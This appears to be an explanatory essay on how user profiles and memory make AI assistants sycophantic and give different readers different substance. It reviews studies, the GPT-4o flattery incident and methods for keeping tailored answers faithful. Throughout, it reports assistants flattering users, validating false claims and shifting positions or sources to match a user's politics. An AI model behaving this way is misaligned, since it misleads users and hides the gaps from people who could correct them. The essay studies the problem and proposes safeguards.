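On average, using the students' conversations made no significant difference to how they rated the explanations. The models also guessed each student's politics, and the students rated the accuracy of those guesses. When a student rated the guess very accurate, explanations written with that student's conversations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when the model declined to guess. The same student rated both the guess and the explanations, so some of this difference could come from students who rate everything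 generously.

Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs, but the user may not have caused all of these differences. The prompt asked for one policy, and the choice of policy could have changed by chance. Measuring how often that happened would require a second explanation written with no history.

Even so, the task shows how an assistant could tailor an explanation without writing anything false. If a conservative and a liberal each asked for a climate policy, it could tell the conservative about nuclear power and the liberal about a carbon tax. Each answer would be fine on its own, but neither user would learn about the other option.

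### Scoring agreement against the claim

A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), accounts for the fact that agreement can be correct. A grader model first labels the validity of the user's claim, for example as "invalid", "contested" or "unverifiable". It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

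The researchers wrote 3,298 prompts, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic persona, and gave them to 14 models. They varied only the text that came before each prompt. In this table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a matching profile describes the persona they wrote the prompt for.

| Text before the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
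| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of the persona's conversations | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Conversations involving a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Maths, science and coding only | −1.45 |
| Another persona's profile | little change |

All 14 models were more likely to agree inappropriately when a matching profile came directly before the prompt. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the average is a poor guide to any particular assistant.

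Another persona's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the increase. Something about the match matters, perhaps because a matching profile makes the user's claim seem more reasonable coming from her. This would also help explain why Kelley and Riedl's random personas didn't change how models assigned blame. It explains less well why unrelated conversations raised agreement in the student study, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

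The increases in the Meta study are much smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, the increase with a profile was 45 points in the student study and at most 21.4 in the Meta study. The student study used only ten questions, limited replies to 75 words and told the model to personalize. I would treat 7 points as the better estimate of what a relevant profile does by itself, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test. Real memories are often sparse or irrelevant, and users aren't usually trying to trap the model.

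How users phrase their claims may matter more than their profiles. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of prompts in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it. The two groups contained different prompts, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between profiles. Still, it suggests that users who want an accurate answer should avoid saying that they won't change their minds.

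### What a memory leaves out

Extracting notes from a conversation may make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) introduces a test in which a user expresses a misconception during a chat and later asks a related question. Across three memory systems and five models, it reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with the plain chat history, and attributes much of the increase to the extraction step.

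A summary can easily lose a correction. Suppose the fan says that trucks push harder than cars, and the assistant explains why they don't. The full conversation contains both messages, but a saved note might record only "believes trucks push harder". The next time she asks about collisions, the model receives her mistake without the correction. This is a plausible explanation for the result, though other kinds of loss could also produce it.

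A tutor should know what a student has misunderstood, so deleting every such note would lose useful information. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants can ignore, limit the influence of, update or use a memory, depending on the situation. In the fan example, the assistant should use the note to choose what to explain, but ignore it when deciding which force is larger.

### Where the agreement comes from

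A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer replies that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this by comparing, in each of three collections of human judgments, how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred the more agreeable reply | Replies equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable reply |
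|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it often appears where the user's claim is valid. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won more often, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

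A general human taste for flattery therefore doesn't fully explain sycophancy. But the researchers only examined the ratings and didn't train any models on them. A model rewarded for agreeing with many true claims could learn to agree with false ones too. Heavy optimization during training could also amplify a weak preference.

Automated graders may also contribute to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small Llama model with rules that emphasized either the value or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. This shows that grading rules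 can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often they do, because the researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Training for a warmer tone can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewrites and asked the models factual and medical questions.

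The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when she said she was sad. Three of the models also went through the same training with replies in a cold style, and did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself probably did not cause the errors.

Each training example was supposed to change only the wording, but the models answered new questions less accurately, which suggests that tone affects more than presentation. The researchers compared just 50 of the rewrites with their originals, so they may have missed some that softened claims. Even if every rewrite was faithful, the models could have learned to write like people who put kindness before correction, since human text contains many examples of a kind tone paired with a reluctance to correct.

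The study doesn't test tailoring directly, because each warm model was warm to everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed the original models to be warm, which is closer to a user asking for a friendlier tone. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at staying accurate while being warm.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

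OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

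This was a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unclear. The episode does show that users can notice a fault in a widely used model within days when it affects many of them in the same obvious way. A fault that appears only for users with a particular history might take much longer to find.

### Readers who can't see each other's answers

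The argument that personalization hides such faults comes from research on advertising. In 2021, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues pointed out in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements and know that the others do too. Online, two people who open the same page may see different ones.

The people an advertisement misleads are often not the ones who complain about it. A financial adviser might report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme that would fool her clients, or a teacher might report one that preys on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If the advertisers show these only to people in debt or to teenagers, the adviser and the teacher never see them. Those who see them may not recognise the problem, and can't know what anyone else was shown.

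Milano and colleagues call this lack of shared context "epistemic fragmentation". It differs from fragmentation of the core content, because two people could get equally complete explanations and still have no way to find that out. It also differs from a filter bubble, in which someone sees only views like her own, because a person can see a wide range of material without knowing what others see.

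Milano and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever online systems personalize information, and their argument applies easily to assistants. A physics teacher who found "and then the floor reacts" in a textbook could tell the class and write to the publisher. If an assistant writes it in a private chat with the fan, the teacher won't see it. The art student can't warn the fan either, because his explanation was about charcoal.

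Giving people different explanations can also make them think they agree when they don't. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) considers models that interpret the same ambiguous term differently for different users. For example, an assistant might tell one resident that "affordable housing" means rent below the market price, and another that it means rent below a third of a tenant's income. Both could then support a plan for affordable housing while expecting different rents. *Filter Babel* (2026) adds that models could translate between people's private vocabularies so smoothly that nobody notices the loss of common ground. Both papers argue that these problems could occur, without establishing how often they do.

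There is better evidence that chatbots give different people different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took positions that matched each user's, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude gave its view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else. Grok accommodated conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user. Grok was the most accommodating to climate sceptics.

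This is reassuring about settled facts and much less so about contested questions. However, Timoneda measured the positions that systems took under pressure, not the content of ordinary explanations. The experiment also didn't involve long-term memory, because the users revealed their politics in the same conversation.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) isolated the effect of memory by giving six models identical search results for questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and changing only a short saved note about the user. When the note recorded a preference for a publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the political right. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources that express misinformation or conspiracy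 theories by 6.3 points.

Citing a preferred publisher may be what the user wants. Citing conspiracy theories to someone who distrusts the mainstream media is harder to defend, since that person hasn't asked for them. Hagar counted citations, though, so the models may sometimes have cited such a source to reject it. Still, two voters who asked the same question and got the same search results would have had different evidence to check.

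### People have always read different sources

One objection is that none of this is new. People have always had different newspapers, teachers and friends, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* itself notes that divergent interpretations aren't unique to language models. Milano and colleagues acknowledge that filter bubbles may polarise people less than researchers once thought. Assistants could even give people more in common if readers of rival newspapers start asking the same few models about the news.

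Differences between readers aren't harmful in themselves. Two people with different textbooks may understand a subject better together than two people with the same one, but they know that their books differ, and each can read the other's. Two users of the same assistant may assume that it told them both the same thing, and neither can look up what it told the other. They can compare answers more easily than they could compare targeted advertisements, but they need some reason to suspect a difference.

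So the argument depends on what people notice and do, and there is little evidence about either. Timoneda and Hagar used scripted users and saved notes, so they couldn't observe whether real people spotted the differences or challenged them. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) is closer to ordinary use, because people with ChatGPT accounts pasted the same 13 questions into their own chatbots and reported whether they had known about ChatGPT's memory. This design can show how much answers vary between real accounts, but not what happens when the users later discuss the subject.

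The most useful missing evidence is a comparison between personalized assistants and ordinary reading. If two people who learn from a personalized assistant disagree no more often than two people who learn from different textbooks, and correct each other just as easily, there would be much less reason to worry about fragmentation.

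## Experiments that fix the content before adapting the presentation

If a user profile can change what an answer claims, one remedy is to withhold the profile until the model has settled the claims. Several research groups have built systems on this idea. The full version answers the question without the profile, adapts that answer to the user, and checks that nothing of substance has changed.

Suppose the basketball fan asks what Newton's third law is. In the first step, the model receives only her question. It answers that forces come in pairs, that the two forces are equal and opposite, that they act on different bodies and so don't cancel out, and that they act at the same time.

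In the second step, the model receives this answer along with her profile and rewrites it using a rebound as the example. Its draft might include, "Your shoes push down on the floor, and then the floor pushes up on them just as hard."

The third step compares the draft with the first answer, claim by claim. The draft keeps the pair of forces, their sizes and directions, and the two bodies. But "and then" contradicts the claim about timing, and the draft omits the point about cancelling. The system can request another draft or give the fan the plain first answer. The art student's version starts from the same first answer, so the two versions can diverge only in the second step.

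### Pref-Aligner

Okite and colleagues measured how often a stated preference turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They first tried to prevent these errors by telling models to think step by step, giving them examples of good answers, or having them criticise their own replies. The results were mixed, with no clear improvement over a simple prompt.

They then built Pref-Aligner, which carries out the first two steps. One copy of a model answers the question without seeing the preference. A second copy receives the question, the answer and the preference, and edits the answer instead of writing a new one. If the preference is irrelevant, the second copy should return the answer unchanged. They reasoned that editing a finished answer is simpler than writing one that is both correct and suited to the user, and so leaves less room for mistakes.

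The main measure was robustness error, calculated over the questions a model answers correctly without a preference. It is the share of these questions on which the model, once given a preference, answers wrongly, fails to follow the preference, or both.

| Model | Robustness error, ordinary prompt | Robustness error, Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
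| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the breakage rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1%, and it stayed about that low when the researchers added irrelevant preferences. The share of answers that were still correct but didn't follow the preference (the robustness error minus the breakage rate) rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, so the model made fewer mistakes but tailored its answers less reliably.

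The low breakage rate is less impressive because Pref-Aligner starts from an answer written without the preference, so only the edit can make a right answer wrong. For the same reason, Pref-Aligner probably misses most of the wrong answers that a preference would have corrected. With the preference in an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B corrected nearly as many answers as it broke. For a strong model, Pref-Aligner is therefore likely to make answers more consistent across users, but it may hardly change overall accuracy. Weaker models have more to gain, because preferences make them lose many more right answers than they add.

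Pref-Aligner also has no third step. Because the test was multiple choice, an edit that kept the correct answer but deleted half the explanation would have counted as a success.

### Identity-robust generation

Zhang and colleagues include a check, and they deal with personal details that appear in the prompt itself, such as "I am a teenager". Their method has three stages:

1. A small language-processing model finds words that describe the user's age, gender, race, religion, education or work. A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer. If it is unsure, it should keep the detail.
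2. The model rewrites the question without the irrelevant details and answers it.
3. If the user would benefit from a different style, the model restyles the answer and checks that the meaning is the same. If it isn't, the user gets the neutral answer.

The first two stages reduced personalization bias, the average distance of each group's score from the mean, by an average of 77% across three models and four tests. Weighting the twelve combinations of model and test equally gives about 69% instead, because the largest drop, from 4.5 points to 0.3, then counts for less.

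A large reduction was almost guaranteed, because two prompts are nearly identical once the system has deleted "I am a teenager" from one and "I am a Hindu" from the other. The deletions also didn't make the answers noticeably worse, which is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B got 80.5% of the questions about misconceptions right, compared with 80.3% when the prompt had never mentioned an identity. On general knowledge, the figures were 50.8% and 51.0%.

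Simply instructing the models not to use or assume an identity was much less dependable. It reduced bias by 11% on misconceptions, 73% on general knowledge and 10% on ambiguous questions, but increased it by 32% on unsafe requests. The 73% reduction came almost entirely from gpt-oss-20B, while Llama's bias on the same test rose slightly. In some cases the instruction did work well. For example, it reduced the effect of the user writing "I was born in 1985" on Llama's accuracy from 2.1 points to less than 0.1, as did the full method.

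Zhang and colleagues tested the restyling stage far less thoroughly than the neutral answer, and the 77% figure doesn't cover restyling. They restyled answers for only two kinds of reader, one with a high-school education and one with a PhD. The two versions differed substantially in reading level but only slightly in quality. Asking for a suitable style without the safeguards widened the quality gap on two of the three tests.

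This is encouraging, but nobody recorded which claims each version contained. Changing the reading level is also a fairly safe kind of tailoring, since a model has more ways to get the physics wrong when it writes a new example than when it shortens a sentence. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the final check rejected a restyled answer, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

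### A larger test of restyling

A fact-checking study provides better evidence. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence about a claim, an existing explanation of why it was true or false, and a reader profile, and asked them to rewrite the explanation for that reader. They used 271 claims, with ten invented readers for each. Three models judged by majority vote whether each rewrite preserved the verdict, stayed within the evidence and kept the necessary qualifications. Two of these judges, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, had also written some of the explanations.

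| Model that rewrote the explanation | Rewrites judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% |

The best current model therefore changed something important in about one rewrite in a hundred, and the smallest in about one in four. The final check is essential with a small model, though it will rarely find such a fault with a model like GPT-6 Astra.

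The researchers also trained the smallest model for the task, which raised its score to 95.8%. The last stage of that training rewarded rewrites preferred by a model simulating the reader. In a separate comparison with a single judge of accuracy, this stage raised the share of rewrites preferred to the original from 82.7% to 89.8%, but lowered the share judged faithful from 95.4% to 93.3%. Faithfulness fell even though the researchers had removed unfaithful rewrites from the candidates they rewarded. No human readers took part, so the preferences only estimate what such readers would like.

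### Reducing the profile's influence inside the model

Sun and colleagues, who built the PFQABench test from long chat histories, leave the history in the prompt and change the model's internal activity. Each of the model's successive layers represents the text as a list of numbers. This list is *h* when the model has no history and *h* + *v* when it has one, where *v* is the shift caused by the history.

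The method first finds the layer where the history most affects the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It then trains a probe on that layer, using factual questions the model got wrong because of the history and personal questions it could answer only with the history. For a new question, the probe estimates the risk that the history is harming the answer.

The hard version of the method subtracts *v* whenever the risk passes a threshold, which takes the model back to *h*. The soft version nudges the numbers towards the pattern typical of factual answers when the risk is above one half, and towards the pattern typical of personal answers when it is below. The mixed version uses the soft nudge at low risk and the hard subtraction at high risk. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it received a summary of the user along with past chats:

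| Method | Personal questions answered correctly | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The mixed version had the highest average of the two scores for all three models and all four ways of supplying the history. In the simulation where small models learned facts from a larger one, it also restored much of the accuracy that the small models had lost because of the history.

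The jump from 17.2% to 75.2% is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. Sun and colleagues chose factual questions that resembled each user's past chats, to make confusion likely. Their prompts also told the model to answer from the chat history, which is a poor instruction for a factual question such as where a film director was born. That instruction may have caused some of the errors that the method corrected.

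The probe may also have learned only to tell factual questions from personal ones, because all its examples of harm were factual and all its examples of benefit were personal. A question that is both, such as "Why was my answer about the truck wrong?", would be a harder test. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so only the company that runs a closed model could add it.

### Is there a neutral answer?

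All the methods that start from a neutral answer face the objection that no such answer exists. Even without a reader profile, a model's answer assumes a level of knowledge, a system of units and a particular country's law. These assumptions suit some default reader, perhaps an educated American adult, and everyone else gets an adaptation of that person's answer.

This can do practical harm. Suppose the first answer to the fan's question leaves unstated that only forces on the same body can cancel. Unlike a physics student, a beginner can't fill in that fact. If the second step may change only the style, the beginner's version will use easier words but still leave the fact out.

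A good first step is to list the claims instead of writing finished prose. The second step is to write each reader's version from the list, adding any background the reader needs. The third is to check that the version includes every claim and that the additions are true. Wen and colleagues' judges already do part of this checking by comparing a rewrite with the evidence as well as the original explanation.

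Somebody still has to choose the claims, and their choice will reflect how they interpret the question. But every reader then depends on the same list, so a teacher who notices a missing claim has found a gap that affects all of them, whereas a gap in one user's private answer may not appear in anyone else's.

### Emphasis and selection

Content and presentation are also hard to separate when the second step decides what to leave out. Okite and colleagues suggest that Pref-Aligner could reduce a worked solution to its final answer for a user who likes straightforward explanations. If the question is how fast the heavier skater accelerates when he pushes the lighter one, "3 metres per second squared" is correct. But a student who reads only that won't learn that the skaters push each other equally hard.

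The same thing happens in Wen and colleagues' published examples. One claim was that carbon dioxide is no problem because the Earth has enough plant life to absorb it. A reader who likes to deliberate was told why having plants doesn't mean they can keep up with emissions, and that the evidence didn't include a measurement of how much they could absorb. A reader who relies on intuition got the verdict and one sentence of support. Both would correctly reject the claim, but only the first would know about the gap in the evidence. The instructions for checking accuracy explicitly allow versions to use different parts of the evidence if each part is sufficient.

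In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that personalized advice can leave out options that would be useful to the user. They identified the useful options for each user and question. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned 86.5% of them when it had no information about the user, but 39.1% when it had a profile and memories.

They then had the models consider whether the user information was necessary before answering. This mostly stopped irrelevant personal remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But GPT-5.4 mini still mentioned only 45.4% of the useful options. Some narrowing is welcome, since few people want twenty suggestions, but users can't choose options they never hear about. The result also supports withholding the profile in the first step rather than asking the model to disregard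 it.

The answer to this objection is to treat the choice of which claims to include as part of the content. The final check should cover missing claims as well as false ones, and a short version should keep every claim on the list, even if it drops the arithmetic. Google's Learn Your Way also reduces the risk by rewriting only selected passages. Emphasis is harder to check, because two versions can contain the same claims but give readers different ideas of which claim matters most.

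### Details that only seem irrelevant

The third objection is that a system may discard something the answer needs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, although the word didn't refer to the user. In another, the system kept the irrelevant detail that the user worked full time, because the question was about Americans' working hours.

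That second mistake is to assume that a fact about the user affects the answer because it is on the same topic as the question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that many systems make this mistake more likely by selecting user information by its similarity to the question. It proposes that the model instead reason about which facts would improve the response.

Such mistakes were rare in Zhang and colleagues' test, where two of the researchers inspected 500 rewritten questions and approved 98.8% of them. But the team had made the questions by attaching arbitrary identities to general-knowledge questions, so nearly every identity was irrelevant. People often volunteer a detail because it matters. If a user writes, "I'm thirteen. How much paracetamol can I take?", deleting the first sentence could lead the model to give an adult's dose. The final check wouldn't catch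 the mistake, because it compares the restyled answer with a neutral answer that is already wrong for a thirteen-year-old.

Discarding the profile can also waste useful information. In *PersonaDual*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between reasoning with the profile and reasoning without it. Across five tests of knowledge and mathematics, the model scored 57.5% with a profile related to the question, 54.7% with no profile and 54.0% with an unrelated one. The gain from related profiles may be inflated, because another model wrote them from the questions and could have included hints. Even so, the results suggest a model can learn to ignore most irrelevant profiles without losing the benefit of relevant ones.

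The safest approach is to keep a detail when in doubt, as Zhang and colleagues instruct their model to do, and to ask the user when a wrong guess could hurt her. Keeping more details leaves more room for bias, but a slightly different answer about a misconception does much less harm than a wrong dose. A less drastic option is to organise the profile instead of deleting parts of it. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted stored memories by area of life, which reduced the influence of memories from unrelated areas by 8.8% on average across seven models. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require a second answer.

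### Which questions the method suits

Fixing the content first works best when the correct answer is the same for everyone and the reader's profile calls only for a different example, reading level or tone. Examples include explaining Newton's third law and answering whether a news story is true. The extra steps take time and computation, so they make more sense for a physics lesson than for a quick question about a film.

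When the answer depends on the reader, the first step has to include the relevant facts about them. For the thirteen-year-old, these are her age, her weight and any illness. Her love of basketball can be added in the second step or left out. Advice depends partly on the reader, so the model can list the good options before it receives the profile, then use the profile to rank them, and tell the user what it has left out.

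Separating the steps is hardest in a long conversation. If the fan asks, "But why doesn't that happen with the truck?", the model can't interpret her question without the earlier messages, which also contain her opinions, her hobby and her way of writing. Zhang and colleagues' method removes only identities that users state outright, so it would leave most of this information in the messages.

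## How to test whether different readers get the same substance

A developer can test any method of protecting the content of tailored answers by changing only the user and checking every answer against a list of claims. This works better than multiple-choice scores, which can't reveal a missing claim, or separate ratings of each text, which can't show whether two readers got the same account.

### The protocol

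1. Choose the questions. Most should have an answer that is the same for everybody, and they should come from real users, who ask vaguer and odder things than examiners do. Include a few whose answer ought to change with the reader, such as a safe dose of paracetamol. Otherwise, an assistant that ignored its users completely would get a perfect result.
2. List the core claims before anyone sees an answer. At least two experts do this separately and then settle their differences. For Newton's third law, they would list the four claims and the link that explains why the forces don't cancel. They also write down the permitted differences, such as the example, the reading level and the order, and decide what would weaken or contradict each claim. An expert who has already read a charming answer that never mentions timing may decide that timing wasn't essential.
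3. Write the reader profiles. Some should differ in only one respect, so that any effect has one possible cause. Others should be as cluttered as a real assistant's memory. Add a control text of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a city.
4. Collect several answers for each profile, several with the control text and several with no profile. Each answer should come from a fresh conversation with the same version of the model. Twenty of each is a reasonable start.
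5. Code each claim in each answer as present, absent, weakened or contradicted. Coders shouldn't see the profile. They will often guess it from the examples, but they needn't know which readers the researchers expect to be worse off.
6. Compare answers written for different readers, and also answers written for the same reader.

Suppose the basketball fan gets this answer: "When you jump for a rebound, your shoes push down on the floor, and then the floor pushes up on you about as hard. Your push acts on the floor and its push acts on you, so they don't cancel."

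A coder would mark three items as present: the pair of forces, the different bodies and the link about cancelling. "About as hard" weakens the claim that the forces are equal, and "and then" contradicts the claim about timing. The answer's coverage, the share of listed items that are present, is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Researchers should count contradictions separately, since a reader is usually better off with no claim about timing than with a false one.

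### Why averages hide fragmentation

Suppose the developer collects 20 answers for each of four readers. These invented counts show how many of the 20 answers contained each item.

| Item | Basketball fan | Art student | Twelve-year-old | Physics student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces come in pairs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| They are equal and opposite | 20 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| They act on different bodies | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
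| They act at the same time | 12 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Why they don't cancel | 20 | 18 | 4 | 19 |
| Coverage | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The mean coverage is 0.90. The four scores differ from it by 0.02, 0, 0.06 and 0.04, so the personalization bias is 0.12 ÷ 4, or 0.03. Even with a bias this small, the twelve-year-old almost never learns why the forces don't cancel. The fan and the art student have nearly the same coverage, but the fan often misses that the forces are simultaneous, and the art student often misses that they are equal.

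The problem is easiest to see in a single pair of answers. Leave the link aside, and suppose the fan's answer has every claim except the one about timing, while the art student's has every claim except the one about equality. Each contains three of the four claims, so both score 0.75 and the personalization bias is zero. But they share only two claims. The Jaccard distance measures this difference:

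Jaccard distance = 1 − (claims in both versions ÷ claims in at least one version)

In this example, the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Two versions with exactly the same claims have a distance of 0, and two with no claims in common have a distance of 1. The distance is useful only alongside coverage, because two versions that omit the same three claims can also have a distance of 0.

Okite and colleagues use the same formula for whole questions and call the result "performance variation". They compare the questions a model answers correctly with a stated preference to those it answers correctly without one. With a preference, GPT-4.1 lost 5.0 of every 100 right answers and gained 3.8 new ones, so the distance between its two sets is 1 − 95/103.8, or about 0.08. The distance was above 0.25 for most of the models they tested.

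Kearney and colleagues separate sensitivity, the share of questions on which a model responds differently to two groups, from bias, a difference that runs in the same direction across all the questions. Llama 3 responded differently to Black and white users on a little under half of the medical questions, and on average it was more likely to recommend that Black users seek medical attention. A model could have the same sensitivity and no bias if it were too cautious with one group about headaches and not cautious enough about chest pain. These errors would cancel out in the average, but the group would still get bad advice about both symptoms.

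When every claim is compared separately, some differences will appear by chance. In the table, eight of the fan's answers lack the claim about timing and none of the art student's do. If the reader made no difference, all eight omissions would fall in one group only about 3 times in 1,000. But five items and six pairs of readers give 30 comparisons per question, or 1,200 in a test with 40 questions, so a few gaps this large could appear by chance. Testers can collect new answers for the suspicious cases and see whether the gaps return.

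### The noise baseline

Some of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses that don't repeat, so testing the effect of a user profile requires asking the same questions again without one. Suppose 5% of the model's correct answers become wrong when it receives a profile, and 4% become wrong when it answers again without one. Only about one percentage point of the five is then due to the profile.

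Even that difference of one percentage point may be due to chance. With 1,000 correct answers, the counts would be 50 and 40. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, which includes zero.

The test in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) keeps a user's first message fixed and changes the name stored for the user. It compares several responses to each prompt to allow for variation between them.

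The same baseline applies to overlap. In the invented table, two of the fan's answers have an average Jaccard distance of about 0.10, because often only one of them mentions timing. Two of the art student's answers differ by about 0.14, and one answer from each reader by about 0.18, if omissions occur independently. The 0.18 should therefore be compared with the average of the two within-reader distances, about 0.12, rather than with zero.

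Differences between explanations that aren't due to the reader's profile still affect people. For example, two basketball fans with identical profiles could get different claims. Making the model more consistent would help them, but rewriting the personalization rules wouldn't.

### Showing that versions are the same

Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are the same, though researchers often conclude that it does. A small enough experiment will rarely find a significant difference, even when the groups do differ.

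An equivalence test requires evidence that two groups are similar, rather than assuming they are until a difference is found. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and try to rule out anything larger in either direction. They can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely within the margin. This amounts to two tests at the usual 5% level, one for each direction. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine delivers as much of its active ingredient as the original.

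The fan's coverage is 0.92 and the art student's is 0.90, each based on 100 coded items, and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points. If the items are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4.7 to 8.7 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't shown equivalence either, because a gap of 8 points remains possible. With 40 such questions and the same scores, the interval would shrink to about 0.9 to 3.1 points. The difference would then be statistically significant, but the two readers' coverage would still count as equivalent because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin.

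Real intervals would be wider, because an answer that omits one item tends to omit others and some questions are harder than others. Researchers can account for this by using the question as the unit of analysis instead of the single item.

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, if the interval ends at 3.1 points, a developer can claim that 4 was always acceptable, and a critic can claim that the limit was 2. The right margin depends on what a reader could lose by missing the information. Five points may be fine for the history of a physical law, but not for a warning that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol.

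The equivalence margin should apply to each core claim, because similar average coverage can hide differences in which claims each reader gets. The fan and the art student differ by 2 points overall but by 40 points on each of two claims.

Contradictions need a stricter rule. If coders find none in 20 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 answers lowers that limit to about 1%. Someone should read each contradiction the coders find, because the rate doesn't distinguish a minor error about timing from a dangerous dose.

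### Questions for readers

Two explanations can make the same claims and still leave their readers with different beliefs. In the electricity experiments, people taught with a flowing-water analogy and people taught with a moving-crowd analogy had the same formula, but the two groups tended to answer differently about a second resistor.

So the protocol also needs people, each of whom reads one version and then answers the same questions as everyone else. Inference questions are about something that follows from the explanation but isn't stated in it, and transfer questions require the reader to apply the explanation to a new situation. Neither kind should mention basketball or charcoal, because that would favour one version. At least one question should cover a case where an analogy in one of the versions fails.

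| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A truck hits a parked car. Which pushes harder on the other? | Neither | The truck, because it is heavier |
| While a hammer touches a nail, is there a moment when only the hammer pushes? | No | Yes, at the start |
| A skater pushes off a wall. If the forces are equal, why does she move? | The wall's push acts on her, and hers acts on the wall | She pushed harder than the wall did |
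| A magnet attracts a nail from a distance. Does the nail pull on the magnet? | Yes, equally hard | No, because they aren't touching |

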